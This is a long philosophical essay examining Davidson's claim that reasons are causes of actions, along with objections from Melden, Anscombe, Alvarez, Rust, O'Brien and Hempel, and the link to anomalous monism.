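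D'Oro's causalist replies with a story about Admiral Nelson, who went on deck at Trafalgar in full uniform and medals and was shot. Some historians think he wanted to die gloriously, and others that he couldn't face the scandal about his mistress at home. But suppose he had briefly lost his memory, thought he was going for a stroll in the park and told nobody. No historian could find this out, but it would still be why he went on deck. D'Oro answers that what went on in someone's mind is irrelevant to whether such an explanation is correct, because a reason explanation presents the action as the rational thing to do and does not describe a psychological process.

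That is hard to believe of Nelson. If he thought he was in a park, then he did not go on deck to die gloriously, however well that story fits his life. But the case supports causalism less than it seems to, because it shows that the right explanation depends on what Nelson really thought, which Ginet could accept. To support Davidson, the example would need a Nelson who both wanted glory and dreaded the scandal, but was moved by only one of these. Many people will feel that there would be a fact about which one moved him. D'Oro could still deny this, and even if she is wrong, calling that fact causal is a further step.

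### Whether "cause" names the difference or explains it

The distinction between truth and evidence protects C2 from Hutto's objection, but it doesn't show that C2 is informative. "The murderer is the person who killed the victim" is a true account of what makes someone a murderer, but we learn nothing from it. We need to ask whether "cause" is a more informative account of what turns "and" into "because".

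A doctor who tells a feverish patient that he has an infection, without knowing which germ is responsible, has not fully explained the fever. Her diagnosis could still be false, because "infection" means something apart from this patient's fever, whereas "You have whatever is giving you a fever" would be true of any feverish patient. Davidson plainly intended "cause" to work like "infection". In the introduction to his collected essays, he says that understanding acting for a reason requires the ordinary notion of cause that we use for non-psychological affairs. In the 1963 paper, he says that cause and effect explain in a sense "that we understand as well as any".

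The philosopher of science Mark Wilson, in *The Rigor of Philosophy & the Complexity of the World*, cites this last remark as an example of misplaced confidence. He says a close look at mechanics reveals many uses of "cause" that do not fit Davidson's picture, though his essay gives no example of one. If he is right, calling a reason a cause leaves open which of these uses we mean. But people can know that a stone broke a window without a single theory that covers every use of "cause", so Davidson may need less than Wilson thinks.

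Hutto raises a different doubt. He says we may mention one reason and not another without trying to name what *produced* the action. We may only be giving information relevant to why it happened. We can explain why a glass broke by saying that it was fragile, even if its molecular structure caused it to break. We can't tell from ordinary talk about reasons whether we are naming what produced an action or only giving relevant information.

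The word "because" does not settle the matter either, since it has uses that are not causal. When a woman becomes a widow because her husband dies, her widowhood follows from his death, given that they were married. His death does not bring it about in the way that a stone breaks a window. So someone can accept that the man runs because he wants to lose weight without accepting that this desire causes him to run, in the ordinary sense of "cause".

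This bears on the charge that Davidson merely relabels "because" as "cause". His argument does show that "reasons explain actions" means more than that reasons fit actions. But suppose a critic uses "cause" for whatever makes the difference between "she had a reason and she acted" and "she acted because she had that reason". Step 4 would then be true by definition, and so would step 5, because anything Ginet or anyone else proposed would count as causation. The argument would succeed, but C2 would add nothing to step 3.

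If Davidson means "cause" in its ordinary sense, step 5 is a real claim, and Ginet may have refuted it. C2 could then be false even though reasons explain actions, so it passes the first part of the test for a substantive claim. But the argument gives the critic no reason to adopt the ordinary sense, since the steps are at least as plausible in the thin sense. To answer the critic, Davidson has to say what calling something a cause implies beyond what "because" already implies.

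## What "cause" commits Davidson to: events and laws

Davidson took about seven years to spell out what he meant by "cause". He outlined it in the 1963 paper, worked out the logic in "Causal Relations" (1967), and drew a conclusion about mind and body in "Mental Events" (1970). That conclusion is not obvious from an everyday explanation such as "he runs because he wants to lose weight".

### Finding an event to be the cause

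Critics concluded that primary reasons, which consist of attitudes and beliefs, can't be causes, because causes seem to be events and a desire to lose weight is a state that someone may be in for years. Davidson replies that we often name states as causes, as when we say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect or that a plate broke because it had a crack. But he admits that this reply is incomplete. The bridge had stood for years with its defect, so something else must have happened on the day it fell. In his view, we can name a state as the cause only if we assume that some event came before the effect as well.

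Davidson therefore needs an event to cause each action. States are not events, but coming to be in a state is one. For example, I may start wanting a melon when I see one. Melden had challenged causalists to say what event makes a driver raise his arm to signal, and he expected them to produce some special feeling or experience. Davidson answers that at some moment the driver noticed his turn coming up, and that was when he signalled. Melden also wanted an event that occurs in all and only the cases where someone raises his arm on purpose. There isn't one, but bridge collapses have causes even though no single kind of event precedes them all.

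Sometimes we cannot say why we acted when we did. A woman who has been meaning all morning to make coffee finally gets up and makes it, but she can't recall anything that prompted her. Davidson compares this to a bridge that falls for no known reason apart from its defect. We are sure some event brought it down, even though we don't know which. His comparison implies that some event also triggered the woman's action, which is more than "reasons explain actions" implies. Someone could agree that she got up because she wanted coffee and still doubt that any particular event prompted her.

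The appeal to events creates a difficulty for C2, the condition that the primary reason for an action is its cause. Suppose hearing his alarm gets the morning runner out of bed. He would hear it whether he ran for company or to lose weight, so hearing it does not determine which reason he runs for. His standing desires must determine that, and they are states. A causalist can say that the desires determine what the alarm leads to, much as the bridge's defect determines that a passing lorry brings it down. That is plausible, but it makes the reason a condition under which something else caused the run. Alvarez finds Davidson "somewhat equivocal" on this point. Davidson accepts that states are causes only given a preceding event, but a few pages later he treats reasons as a class of events.

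### One event under many descriptions

The man at the switch wanted to turn on the light. This explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, although flipping the switch and alerting the prowler were the same event. Davidson holds that causation, by contrast, is extensional, meaning that it holds between events however we describe them. If a fall from a ladder caused Smith's death, and Smith was the first man on the moon, then the fall caused the death of the first man on the moon, even if that description puzzles the listener.

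Davidson relied on this in 1963, though he later admitted that at the time he had "no definite idea" of what he meant by the description of an event. He offered an account in "Causal Relations", where he takes a sentence like "Jack fell down, and this caused him to break his crown" to mean that there were two events, a fall of Jack's and a breaking of his crown, and that the first caused the second. On this analysis, "caused" relates two particular events, as "preceded" does.

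The alternative is to treat "caused" as joining two whole sentences, as "because" does. Davidson argues that this leads to absurdity. Suppose it is true that the fact that there was a fire caused it to be the case that the pig was roasted. He assumes that this statement stays true if we replace a name or description with another for the same thing, or replace a sentence with a logically equivalent one. We can then argue as follows:

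1. "There was a fire" is logically equivalent to "{x : x = x and there was a fire} = {x : x = x}". The class on the right contains everything. The class on the left also contains everything if there was a fire, and otherwise it is empty.
2. Nero fiddled. So {x : x = x and Nero fiddled} also contains everything, and we may put it in place of the class on the left.
3. The resulting sentence, "{x : x = x and Nero fiddled} = {x : x = x}", is logically equivalent to "Nero fiddled".
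4. So the fact that Nero fiddled caused it to be the case that the pig was roasted.

The argument would work just as well with any other truth in place of Nero's fiddling. One could block it by rejecting one of the rules of replacement, but Davidson prefers to give up the idea that "caused" joins sentences.

Some ordinary sentences don't fit his treatment. For example, we might say that a collapse was caused not by the fact that a bolt gave way but by the fact that it gave way so suddenly. If the bolt gave way only once, and suddenly, there is only one event, and it can't both be the cause and not be the cause. Davidson says that in such sentences "caused" means "causally explains", and that explanations typically relate statements rather than events.

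This separates C2 from the thin reading, on which calling reasons causes only means that they explain actions. Suppose the man's suddenly wanting the light on caused him to flip the switch. Since his flipping the switch was the same event as his alerting the prowler, it also caused his alerting the prowler. But it does not *explain* his alerting the prowler, so Davidson cannot just mean "explain" by "cause".

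A critic can still reply that one event "causes" another whenever the first explains the second under some pair of descriptions. This relation is also extensional, but she has defined it entirely in terms of explanation. To show that he means more than this, Davidson has to say more about causes.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, de Pinedo objects to extensionality itself. She argues that if one event can be described in quite different vocabularies, it must be "noumenal", Kant's term for a thing as it is independently of our concepts. She thinks this conflicts with Davidson's own later attack on the idea that our concepts organise some unconceptualised material. But an event can have several descriptions even if we can't think of it without using one. We can identify the event at the switch as the flipping or as the alerting, and then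 discover that these are the same event.

### Laws that nobody has to know

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave Davidson a reason to say more about causes. They agreed with Hume that an ordinary causal statement implies a generalization. But they argued that when we say a man handed over his wallet because someone threatened him, we do not imply that he would do it again in the same circumstances. They concluded that motives are not causes of the ordinary kind.

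Many causalists answered that we do have rough laws about motives and could refine them. Davidson thinks this is a delusion. The consideration we later call *the* reason was often only one of many when the person acted. To predict what he would do, we would need to know the relative strength of each of his desires and beliefs, and we cannot learn that by refining a generalization about what threatened people do.

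Davidson instead finds an ambiguity in Hume. Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. This could mean that "A caused B" implies a particular law, stated in the terms we used to describe A and B. Or it could mean only that *some* law covers A and B under *some* true descriptions of them. Davidson accepts only the weaker claim. He can be certain that a rock broke a window because he saw it happen, even if he knows no law that predicts which blows break which windows.

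Davidson imagines that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Then the event reported on page 5 caused the one reported on page 13, but nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. Davidson thinks it "only slightly less ridiculous" to look for a law relating hurricanes to catastrophes. A law that predicted the damage precisely would not use either concept. Similarly, a law that covers a reason and an action might describe both in neurological, chemical or physical terms.

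This answers Hart and Honoré. People who receive the same threat may react differently, and yet a law may cover each case. Rough generalizations about threats are still useful, since they give us evidence that there is such a law. (Davidson later argued with the philosopher of science Carl Hempel about whether explaining an action requires empirical laws.)

In a footnote, Davidson turns the weaker reading into a rough analysis. "A caused B" is true if and only if A and B have descriptions that, when substituted for "A" and "B", produce a sentence that follows from a true causal law. This condition may be too easy to satisfy. Suppose Tom sneezed in Leeds at noon on 3 May, and an hour later a landslide blocked a road in Peru. It is true that whenever Tom sneezes in Leeds at noon on that day, a landslide blocks that road an hour later, because the generalization has only one instance. If any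 true generalization counted as a causal law, Tom's sneeze would have caused the landslide.

Davidson replies that not every true generalization is a causal law. The instances of a causal law confirm it, and the law supports claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Tom's sneeze gives us no reason to expect a landslide after anyone else's, or to think one would have followed if his neighbour had sneezed instead. Davidson concedes that these remarks about laws are not an analysis.

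Davidson did not claim to define causation by laws in "Causal Relations" (1967) either. He suggests there that a full causal law has two parts. One guarantees that an event of kind F causes an event of kind G after a fixed interval, and the other that an event of kind G has a cause of kind F that much earlier. If we know such a law and that exactly one F occurred at three o'clock, we can deduce that it caused a particular G. But the law itself contains the word "causes", so this account could not teach someone what causation is unless they already understood it.

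Davidson can answer the critic who defined "cause" in terms of explanation, because causation on his account requires a law covering the two events, and the relation she defined does not.

### From causes to anomalous monism

In "Mental Events", Davidson combines this view of causation with two claims about the mind. He counts an event as mental if we can pick it out using verbs like "believe", "intend" or "notice", and he counts intentional actions as mental events. A strict law is an exceptionless law within a closed theory, meaning a theory that covers everything affecting the events it deals with. An ideal physics would be such a theory. The argument runs as follows:

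1. Some mental events cause physical events, or are effects of them.
2. When one event causes another, the two fall under a strict law when suitably described.
3. There are no strict laws about events described in mental terms.
4. Suppose that a mental event *m* causes a physical event *p*. By 2, a strict law covers *m* and *p* under some descriptions.
5. By 3, that law does not describe *m* in mental terms. It must therefore be a physical law, so *m* has a physical description.
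6. An event with a physical description is a physical event. So *m* is a physical event.

The same reasoning applies when a physical event causes a mental one. Davidson calls the result anomalous monism. The view is monist because it identifies mental events with physical events, and anomalous because no strict laws cover these events when they are described as mental. Even someone who knew the complete physical history of the world might be unable to predict a single decision described as a decision. Critics have asked whether the fact that an event is a decision then makes any difference to what it causes.

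Davidson illustrates the first premise with the sinking of the battleship *Bismarck*. If someone sank it, then perceptions, calculations and decisions helped cause it to sink. Perception can also supply an example of a physical event causing a mental one, since a ship's approach causes a man who sees it approaching to believe that it is.

Davidson assumes the law premise without arguing for it, but he does argue that there are no strict laws about the mental. Suppose we try to say in purely behavioural terms what it is to believe that there is life on Mars. We might say that the believer makes the sound "Yes" when someone makes the sounds "Is there life on Mars?" But this works only if he understands English, means to answer and takes the sounds as a question. Each time we repair the account, we need another condition that mentions the mind. Davidson thinks this happens because we can't attribute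 beliefs one at a time, but have to fit each one with the person's other beliefs, desires and intentions in a way that makes him reasonably rational. Physics has no such requirement.

This argues against strict laws connecting the mental with the physical. Purely psychological laws could not be strict either, because too many non-mental things affect the mind. A falling branch, for example, can end a train of thought. Davidson admits that none of what he says here "deserves to be called a proof", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* describes his remarks on rationality as "loose ruminations". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that none of the three premises has won anything like universal support. Epiphenomenalists, for instance, deny that a decision could cause a ship to sink, because they think mental events have no physical effects.

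"Reasons explain actions" entails none of this. C2 doesn't entail all of it either, so someone can accept C2 and reject anomalous monism. C2 does bring us close to the first premise, but we need the extra claim that actions are bodily movements. If a reason causes a bodily movement, then something mental causes something physical.

It is less clear whether the law requirement is part of C2. Davidson understood C2 to include it, since in 1963 he wrote of laws "whose existence is required if reasons are causes of actions". But someone with a different view of causation could accept the wording of C2, "the primary reason for an action is its cause", and reject the requirement. For example, a dualist might hold that an immaterial mind moves the body without any strict law. Davidson classifies Cartesianism as "anomalous dualism", which accepts that no laws connect mind and body but denies that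 mental events are physical.

C2 does not, however, include the claim that there are no strict mental laws. Davidson needed that claim to argue from causation to monism, but a psychologist who hoped to discover strict laws of desire could still accept C2.

There is also a gap between C2 and the monism. In "Mental Events", Davidson says his theory "is silent about processes, states, and attributes" if these are not events. Primary reasons consist of attitudes, many of which are long-standing states. So even if the argument shows that noticing the turn is a physical event, it does not show that the driver's lifelong wish to arrive safely is physical.

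### Anscombe on causes without laws

Anscombe's *Causality and Determination* (1971) attacks the law requirement. She says that philosophers as different as Spinoza, Hume and Kant took for granted that causes necessitate their effects or fall under exceptionless generalizations. They assumed that if an effect occurs in one case but not in a seemingly similar one, the cases must differ in some relevant way. She grants that looking for a difference is often sensible but denies that there must always be one. She thinks the common feature of all causes is that their effects derive from them, as a child comes from its parents. We learn to recognize this derivation as we learn verbs such as "push", "burn" and "knock over".

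In Anscombe's example, I have had only one contact with a person who has a contagious disease, and I catch it. I can conclude that I caught it from that person, even though a doctor I had asked beforehand might only have said, "maybe you will, maybe not". Davidson can accept this, because he requires only that a law exist, not that anyone know it. Anscombe anticipates this reply and objects that it merely assumes there is something more to know. Steward (2022), in *What does causality have to do with necessity?*, thinks the example is inconclusive, since Anscombe allows that people might know causes without satisfactorily understanding what causation involves.

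Anscombe also argues that we cannot supply the generalizations. Damp or a lack of oxygen may prevent a substance from igniting when it reaches its flash-point, and we could never list everything that might interfere. She thinks the law is really that if the substance reaches that temperature and doesn't ignite, something must have caused it not to. Davidson would call this a rough generalization and expect the strict law to use other concepts, as with the hurricane. As Steward notes, someone might try to cover every possible interference by describing the state of the whole world just before the effect. But we would still need a reason to believe that such a description guarantees the effect.

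Another of Anscombe's examples comes from the physicist Richard Feynman. A bomb will go off if a Geiger counter registers a certain reading, which nearby radioactive material may or may not produce. Nothing determines in advance whether the bomb will explode, but if it does, we will know what caused it. This refutes the claim that causes always necessitate their effects. Davidson speaks of deterministic laws in "Mental Events", but he adds that his reasoning doesn't require laws to be deterministic. Elsewhere he counts the statistical laws of physics as serious laws because they fix definite probabilities. A statistical law of radioactive decay could therefore cover the explosion.

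Anscombe's example of a ball in a pipe is more troublesome. A machine throws out many balls, which bounce off one another and off the sides before dropping into a row of pipes. If we tried to calculate where one of them would land, tiny errors of measurement would multiply at each impact. We would eventually have to measure below the scale at which anyone still believes Newton's mechanics holds. Anscombe concludes that we could have no grounds for calling the ball's path determined unless we already believed in some system that determines it.

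Davidson could again fall back on statistical laws, but Steward can ask why we should believe that *any* single theory covers everything that happens to the ball. She connects this question with an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in which a physicist trying to predict where the wind will carry a thousand-dollar bill has only a partial model of the situation. On Cartwright's view, as Steward presents it, believing that a complete model exists is a matter of faith.

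Steward concludes that Anscombe has not shown that causes can lack covering laws, but has removed our grounds for thinking that they must have them. This is a problem for Davidson, because he had only assumed that they must. He later defended the assumption in "Laws and Cause" (1995), arguing that our concept of a physical object is the concept of something whose changes follow laws. This argument may work for bridges and windows, but it is less clear that it can help with a decision before we know that the decision is a physical event, which is what Davidson wanted to use the law premise to prove.

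The law requirement passes the first part of the test for a substantive claim, since reasons could explain actions without it. It is more doubtful whether it passes the second part, which is that something could count against it. If we look for a law and fail to find one, Davidson can always say that we used the wrong concepts. Still, we would have some reason to reject the requirement if physics turned out to be a collection of partial theories with gaps between them.

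If Anscombe is right about causation, C2 could be true even though the argument for monism fails. Hart and Honoré's objection would also fail, because it assumed that ordinary causes imply generalizations. Anscombe's view would therefore remove an obstacle to calling reasons causes, although she thought it a mistake to call them that.

But a causalist who gives up laws has to say what else distinguishes causing from explaining. Saying that the action "derives from" the reason is not enough. As Steward points out, conclusions also derive from premises, and we would probably have to call the derivation *causal* to specify which kind we mean. Many non-causalists would accept that an action derives from a reason in roughly the way a conclusion derives from premises.

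### Alvarez on what the brain causes

Alvarez objects to the claim that an action such as raising an arm is a movement of the body, which we added to C2 to reach the first premise of the argument for monism. Her objection does not concern laws. She holds that raising my arm is my *causing* it to rise, and therefore cannot be the same event as its rising. If so, neural events that cause my arm to rise cause the result of my action, but do not thereby cause the action itself.

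Alvarez compares this with moving a table. My moving the table is distinct from the table's motion, which I bring about. Some philosophers accept this for tables but not for arms, because I move a table by doing something else, such as pushing it, whereas I raise my arm directly. Alvarez thinks this difference doesn't matter, because in both cases there is a causing and an event caused.

Davidson himself makes Alvarez's distinction in the case of the switch, where he separates the man's turning on the light from the light's going on. He says that flipping the switch caused the light to go on but did not cause the man's turning on the light, because the flipping *was* his turning it on. Alvarez can fairly ask why he doesn't also distinguish a man's raising his arm from the arm's going up.

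Davidson's reply to Melden does not answer this question. Melden often identified actions with bodily movements and accepted that the movements have causes, but he denied that these causes also cause the actions. Davidson calls this a contradiction, and given that causation is extensional, he is right. If raising an arm and the arm's rising are one event, whatever caused the rising caused the raising, however we describe the event. But Alvarez does not contradict herself, because she denies that actions are bodily movements.

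Alvarez also cites a problem that Davidson raised about his own view and, she says, never dealt with satisfactorily. An arm's going up takes place where the arm is, but a man's raising his arm seems to take place where the whole man is. The problem does not seem very serious, because we can say who did something without saying that it happened everywhere he was. When a man frowns, for example, it is the whole man who frowns, but we locate the frown on his face.

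Her charge that Davidson confuses a causing with what it causes is more serious. His best answer is still that "raising" describes the arm's rising in terms of its cause, so there is no separate event of causing. Whether that is right depends on what sort of event an action is, which the covering-law requirement doesn't help us decide.

Even if Alvarez is right, anomalous monism may survive, because its first premise requires only that some mental events cause physical events or are effects of them. Davidson can argue, without mentioning any action, that a sailor's noticing an approaching ship is a physical event, because the ship's approach causes it. The objection threatens C2 more, because C2 names the reason as the cause of the action itself. Alvarez mentions causalists who take the action to be the causing of the bodily movement by the agent's mental states. They can still hold that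 the driver's noticing his turn and wanting to signal caused his arm to go up. But on their view, this causing *is* his raising his arm, so they can no longer say that his reason caused him to raise it.

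## Whether the cause tells us anything new

Even if wanting to signal caused a driver to raise his arm, it might be unhelpful to say so. If a passenger asks why he signalled and we answer that he wanted to, she may feel that we have dodged her question, because wanting to do something seems so close in meaning to doing it. In the 1950s and early 1960s, many philosophers thought this closeness prevented a want from being a cause of the action. A milder worry is that the want causes the action but doesn't explain it. "He signalled because he wanted to" can sound as empty as the claim, made by a would-be doctor in a Molière play, that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive power".

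### Melden's logical connection argument

Melden argued in *Free Action* (1961) that wants cannot be causes. He was attacking a picture he traced back to Hobbes, on which wanting something is an inner event, such as a feeling of tension or a bodily drive, that sets behaviour in motion. His argument relies on Hume's view that a cause must be distinct from its effect, and it runs roughly as follows:

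1. If a want is a cause in Hume's sense, we must be able to describe it without mentioning anything distinct from it, including what the person wants and what he does to get it.
2. A want is always a want for something, so we can't describe it as a want without mentioning that thing.
3. So a want is not a cause in Hume's sense.

An itch could be a cause in this sense, since we can describe it without saying what it makes anyone do. Melden thought physiological events were "blind" in the same way and therefore could not be desires.

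Melden also objected to defining an action as a bodily movement plus a desire. If raising my arm is my arm's going up together with my desire to raise it, the definition is circular. He thought that starting with desires for things, such as food, instead of desires to do things would not avoid the circle, because we can't separate wanting food from wanting to get it. A man with no money who sees food in a shop may not want to steal it, but he still wants to get it. If he didn't, Melden says, he couldn't be tempted.

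The circle is a problem for anyone who hopes to define action without using the idea of doing something. It is much less of a problem for C2, the condition that the primary reason for an action is its cause. Feet cause footprints, for example, even though we can't define "footprint" without mentioning feet.

The main argument fails at step 1. In *The Logical Connection Argument*, Cam (1978) observes that philosophers often conflated several versions of the argument. All the versions assume that cause and effect must be distinct existences. Melden and others inferred that our *descriptions* of a cause must be independent too, but Davidson denied that this follows.

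In one version of the argument, giving a reason redescribes the action, so there seems to be only one event and nothing to cause it. Davidson again answers that we can redescribe an event by mentioning its cause. In an example from Speaks, describing a patient's pain as the event caused by the dentist's drilling doesn't make the drilling and the pain the same event.

Davidson has a neater reply to the more general version. Suppose a spark caused a fire. Since the spark is the cause of the fire, we can replace "the spark" in "The spark caused the fire" and get "The cause of the fire caused the fire". This sentence is analytic, meaning that it is true because of what its words mean (given that the fire had a cause). But it is still about the spark and the fire, and the spark still caused the fire. The truth of a causal statement depends on which events it is about, so describing them differently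 can make the statement analytic without changing whether one caused the other.

Davidson also doubts that the descriptions are as closely connected as Melden thought. The man at the switch flipped it because he wanted to turn on the light, but Davidson sees no logical relation between "my flipping the switch" and "my wanting to turn on the light". "My turning on the light" looks closer to "my wanting to turn on the light", but Davidson calls even this link grammatical rather than logical. The man could want to turn on the light and stay in his chair, or turn it on by accident when he leans against the wall.

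This is enough to refute Melden, but although "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true, nobody could learn from it why the fire started. Sayre-McCord (1989) makes this objection to Davidson's reply in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*. Explanations depend on how we describe things, so someone could agree that reasons are causes and still hold that explaining actions is fundamentally different from explaining nature.

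He gives the example of Isolde, who left her room surreptitiously. She wanted to see her beloved alone more than she wanted any competing option, and she believed that leaving surreptitiously was the best way to do so, all things considered. It seems to follow from this description of her attitudes that she left surreptitiously. We don't need a law of nature to get from the attitudes to the action, whereas we would need one in physics, on the view that scientific explanations work by citing laws.

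Sayre-McCord accepts the conceptual connection but denies that it sets psychology apart. He thinks we define beliefs and desires at least partly by their function, and that something described by its function can be connected both conceptually and causally to what it does. A thermostat, for example, is by definition a device that switches the heating on when a room gets cold, and it also causes the heating to come on. Natural scientists describe many things by their function too. He therefore concludes that something is wrong with the law-based model if explanations of this kind don't fit it.

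### Wanting and being soluble

Davidson considers the closest possible connection between a reason and an action. Suppose that saying a man wanted to turn on the light just meant that he would do anything he believed would turn it on. If he believed that flipping the switch would turn it on, it would follow logically that he flipped it. In the same way, if a tablet is water-soluble and someone puts it in water, it follows that it dissolves.

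Even then, Davidson says, naming the cause would give some information, because the implication holds in only one direction. We can infer from the want and the belief that the man flipped the switch, but he might have flipped it for another reason, such as to wake his brother. But Davidson concedes that solubility explains dissolving in a "relatively trivial way". Learning that the tablet has a particular crystalline structure would be far more interesting, since we would need experiments to find out that things with this structure dissolve in water.

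Davidson thinks that citing a desire to explain an action tells us more than citing solubility to explain why something dissolved. He assumes that solubility is defined by a single test, whether the thing dissolves in water. A desire shows in the actions it gives someone a reason to do, but also in feelings and in actions that it doesn't rationalize. Suppose a woman wants to win a chess tournament, and studies openings because she thinks this will help. She may also sleep badly the night before and drum her fingers while a rival is playing well, though she does neither in order to win. If she slept soundly and never asked about the results, we might suspect that she studied openings for some other reason.

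This is a good answer for lasting desires, and it fits Pigden's view that a want disposes someone to do more than the action being explained. But it helps little with the man who hums for no further reason, since his desire to hum may show itself only in his humming. The other signs of a desire also help Davidson only up to a point. They show that the chess player's desire to win is distinct from her studying, but a non-causalist can accept this and still deny that the desire caused her to study.

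### Naming the particular reason

Rust's objection from motion sickness is about the word "action" rather than "want". It assumes that an action is by definition a bodily movement caused by a belief and a desire, so citing them can't causally explain it. *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009) attributes this definition to Humeans, citing Davidson's 1963 paper. Davidson later wrote that if he pays a bill by writing a cheque, necessarily he wrote the cheque because he wanted to pay the bill and believed that he would be paying it.

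Rust thinks we misunderstand the "because" in "Because I wanted to turn on the light", though he doesn't claim this is a bad answer. The word introduces a cause in "My car stopped because it was out of gas" and evidence in "My car must be out of gas because it stopped". In "He is a bachelor because he is an unmarried male", it only clarifies what we mean by calling him a bachelor.

If a passenger asks why she has motion sickness, "because of the movement of the boat" is a much better answer than "because of the motion". But according to Rust, it still doesn't give her a causal explanation, because the boat's movement is just a kind of motion, and she already knew that motion had made her ill. It clarifies that her motion sickness is seasickness. Similarly, "because I wanted to turn on the light" clarifies that flipping the switch was an act of turning on the light, not of alerting a prowler.

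One of Rust's readers replied that the bodily movement and the action are the same event, so explaining the movement also explains the action. Davidson can't give this reply, because he holds that explanation, unlike causation, depends on how we describe events. In his example, flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same event, but wanting the light on explains why the man flipped the switch, not why he alerted the prowler. So Davidson can't say that a reason explains an event as an action merely because it explains the same event as a movement.

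Another reader gave a better reply, using the example of a woman who asks Bob a hard question. When we call this an action, we commit ourselves only to the claim that *some* belief and desire caused it. If we then learn that she wanted to embarrass him, we learn which desire it was. Rust agreed that this is informative and might even be called explanatory, but he denied that it is *causally* explanatory.

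We can test Rust's denial on food poisoning, which is by definition an illness caused by something in food or drink. Suppose a man ate oysters and chicken on Friday and had food poisoning by Saturday. His doctor investigates and tells him that the oysters caused it. He already knew that he had eaten oysters and that something he had eaten had made him ill. He has now learned that it was the oysters and not the chicken, which is clearly a causal discovery. Rust's view implausibly implies that the doctor has only told him which kind of food poisoning he has, and has not explained his illness causally.

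Seasickness and carsickness may also differ only in that a boat causes one and a car causes the other. If a passenger feels ill on deck after driving along a winding road to the harbour, we can't tell her which she has without saying what caused it. Rust is right that "because of the movement of the boat" clarifies what kind of sickness it is. But it does so by giving a cause, so he can't use the clarification as evidence that the answer isn't causal.

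Another comment on Rust's posts makes a similar point with an exploding refrigerator. Anyone who looks for a causal explanation of the explosion already assumes that some physical event caused it, but they still learn something when they hear that an old meatloaf had become explosive and that a spark from the refrigerator light set it off. Rust could answer that the word "explosion", unlike "motion sickness", does not contain the idea of a particular kind of cause, but could not give that answer to the example of food poisoning.

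So Rust has not shown that reasons can't causally explain actions, but his opponents still have to show that they do, because the informative part of "She wanted to embarrass him" might have nothing to do with causes. O'Brien (2018) defends a similar view in *Action explanation and its presuppositions*. She holds that when we seek and give such explanations, the rational features of the person's attitudes explain the action, and we only presuppose their causal features. If she is right, reason explanations aren't causal explanations.

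This fits the usual case, in which Bob's friends don't understand why the woman asked her question. They take it for granted that something moved her to ask, and want to know what she saw in asking. But suppose they already know that she wanted to embarrass Bob and that she also wanted to know the answer. Either desire makes asking reasonable. If they then learn that she asked only to embarrass him, they learn nothing new about what made asking reasonable. They learn which desire moved her, which they had not presupposed. A follower of Ginet may deny that this is a fact about causes, since he may think that an accompanying intention determines which desire she acted on.

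O'Brien's conclusion is also compatible with C2. If we presuppose that a reason has causal features whenever we explain an action by it, the reason may well be a cause. She rejects Davidson's further claim that reason explanation is a kind of causal explanation. One could therefore agree with Davidson that reasons cause actions but disagree with him about why mentioning reasons helps explain those actions.

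Davidson gave the better reply to Rust twenty years earlier, in "Problems in the Explanation of Action" (1987), where he calls the same problem "the Molière factor". He admits that if we say a man crushed a snail because he wanted to crush it, we say little more than that he did it intentionally. But most reason explanations tell us more. It may be far from obvious, for example, that someone put his foot down in order to crush a snail. Davidson adds that a person usually has a vast number of belief–desire pairs that could have caused the action, and that a reason explanation gets much of its force from specifying which of them actually did.

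Davidson defends Molière's doctor a little. A pill with no dormitive power can still put someone to sleep because she expects it to work. Saying that a pill has this power may therefore be informative, since it rules out a placebo. In "Could There Be a Science of Rationality?" (1995), however, he says that if a pill puts you to sleep, it adds nothing to say that something about it had the power to do so. The two remarks are consistent because they are about different claims. Even a placebo has *something* about it that can put people to sleep, such as looking like medicine, so we learn something only if we hear what sort of power the pill had. Likewise, Bob's friends learn nothing from hearing that something in her mind made her ask, but they learn a good deal from hearing that she wanted to embarrass him.

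### Ada's calculator and the missing law

Hempel thought that explanations by reasons needed general laws. He argued in 1961, in an address called "Rational Action", that they have the same logical character as explanations of anything else. An earlier writer, William Dray, had proposed that we explain what someone did by showing that it was the appropriate thing to do in her situation. Hempel objected that this can't explain why she did in fact do it, because people don't always do what is appropriate. He replaced Dray's principle with a generalization about rational agents:

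1. A was in a situation of type C.
2. A was a rational agent.
3. In a situation of type C, any rational agent will do X.
4. So A did X.

Davidson replied in "Hempel on Explaining Action" (1976). He agreed with Hempel that if one event causes another, some law covers them under some description. They disagreed about whether someone who explains an action has to refer to a law she knows. As Davidson reads him, Hempel held that every explanation refers at least indirectly to known empirical laws.

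To see what such a law might be, Davidson imagines a woman called Ada who presses the seven, the two, the nine and the cube root button on her calculator. She wants to take the cube root of 729 and believes that she will do so by pressing these buttons in this order. Davidson treats her want as a disposition, and we can express a disposition as a law about the person who has it. We can then deduce what she does:

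1. If Ada believes that some action would be her taking the cube root of 729, she performs that action.
2. Ada believes that pressing these buttons would be her taking the cube root of 729.
3. So Ada presses these buttons.

Davidson introduces this account as "obviously false", though it would be just what Hempel wanted, since the law in the first line isn't true. People usually do nothing about a given desire, even when they know how to satisfy it. Nobody does everything she thinks would satisfy it, either. Ada could have worked out the root on paper or borrowed her neighbour's calculator, but she did neither.

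A weaker law, which says only that someone with a desire *tends* to act on it, would explain little. Davidson thinks the frequency with which people do the things they have some reason to do is "vanishingly small". He compares the number of actual adulteries with the number that people commit, in the Bible's phrase, in the heart. The frequency is not zero, and Ada could not have pressed the buttons intentionally without some suitable reason. So her desire and belief do provide a statistical explanation, but a very poor one, like explaining four heads in a row by saying that a coin will do that every so often.

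Yet we seem to explain Ada's behaviour very well by mentioning her desire and belief. Davidson concludes that this explanation works so well because motives explain an action only if they *cause* it in the right way. (They can also cause it in the wrong way, as in his example of a man who breaks a pot by accident.) We often explain other events equally well without a reliable generalization. Most lightning strikes don't start forest fires, but if we know that lightning started a particular fire, we don't wonder how something so improbable happened.

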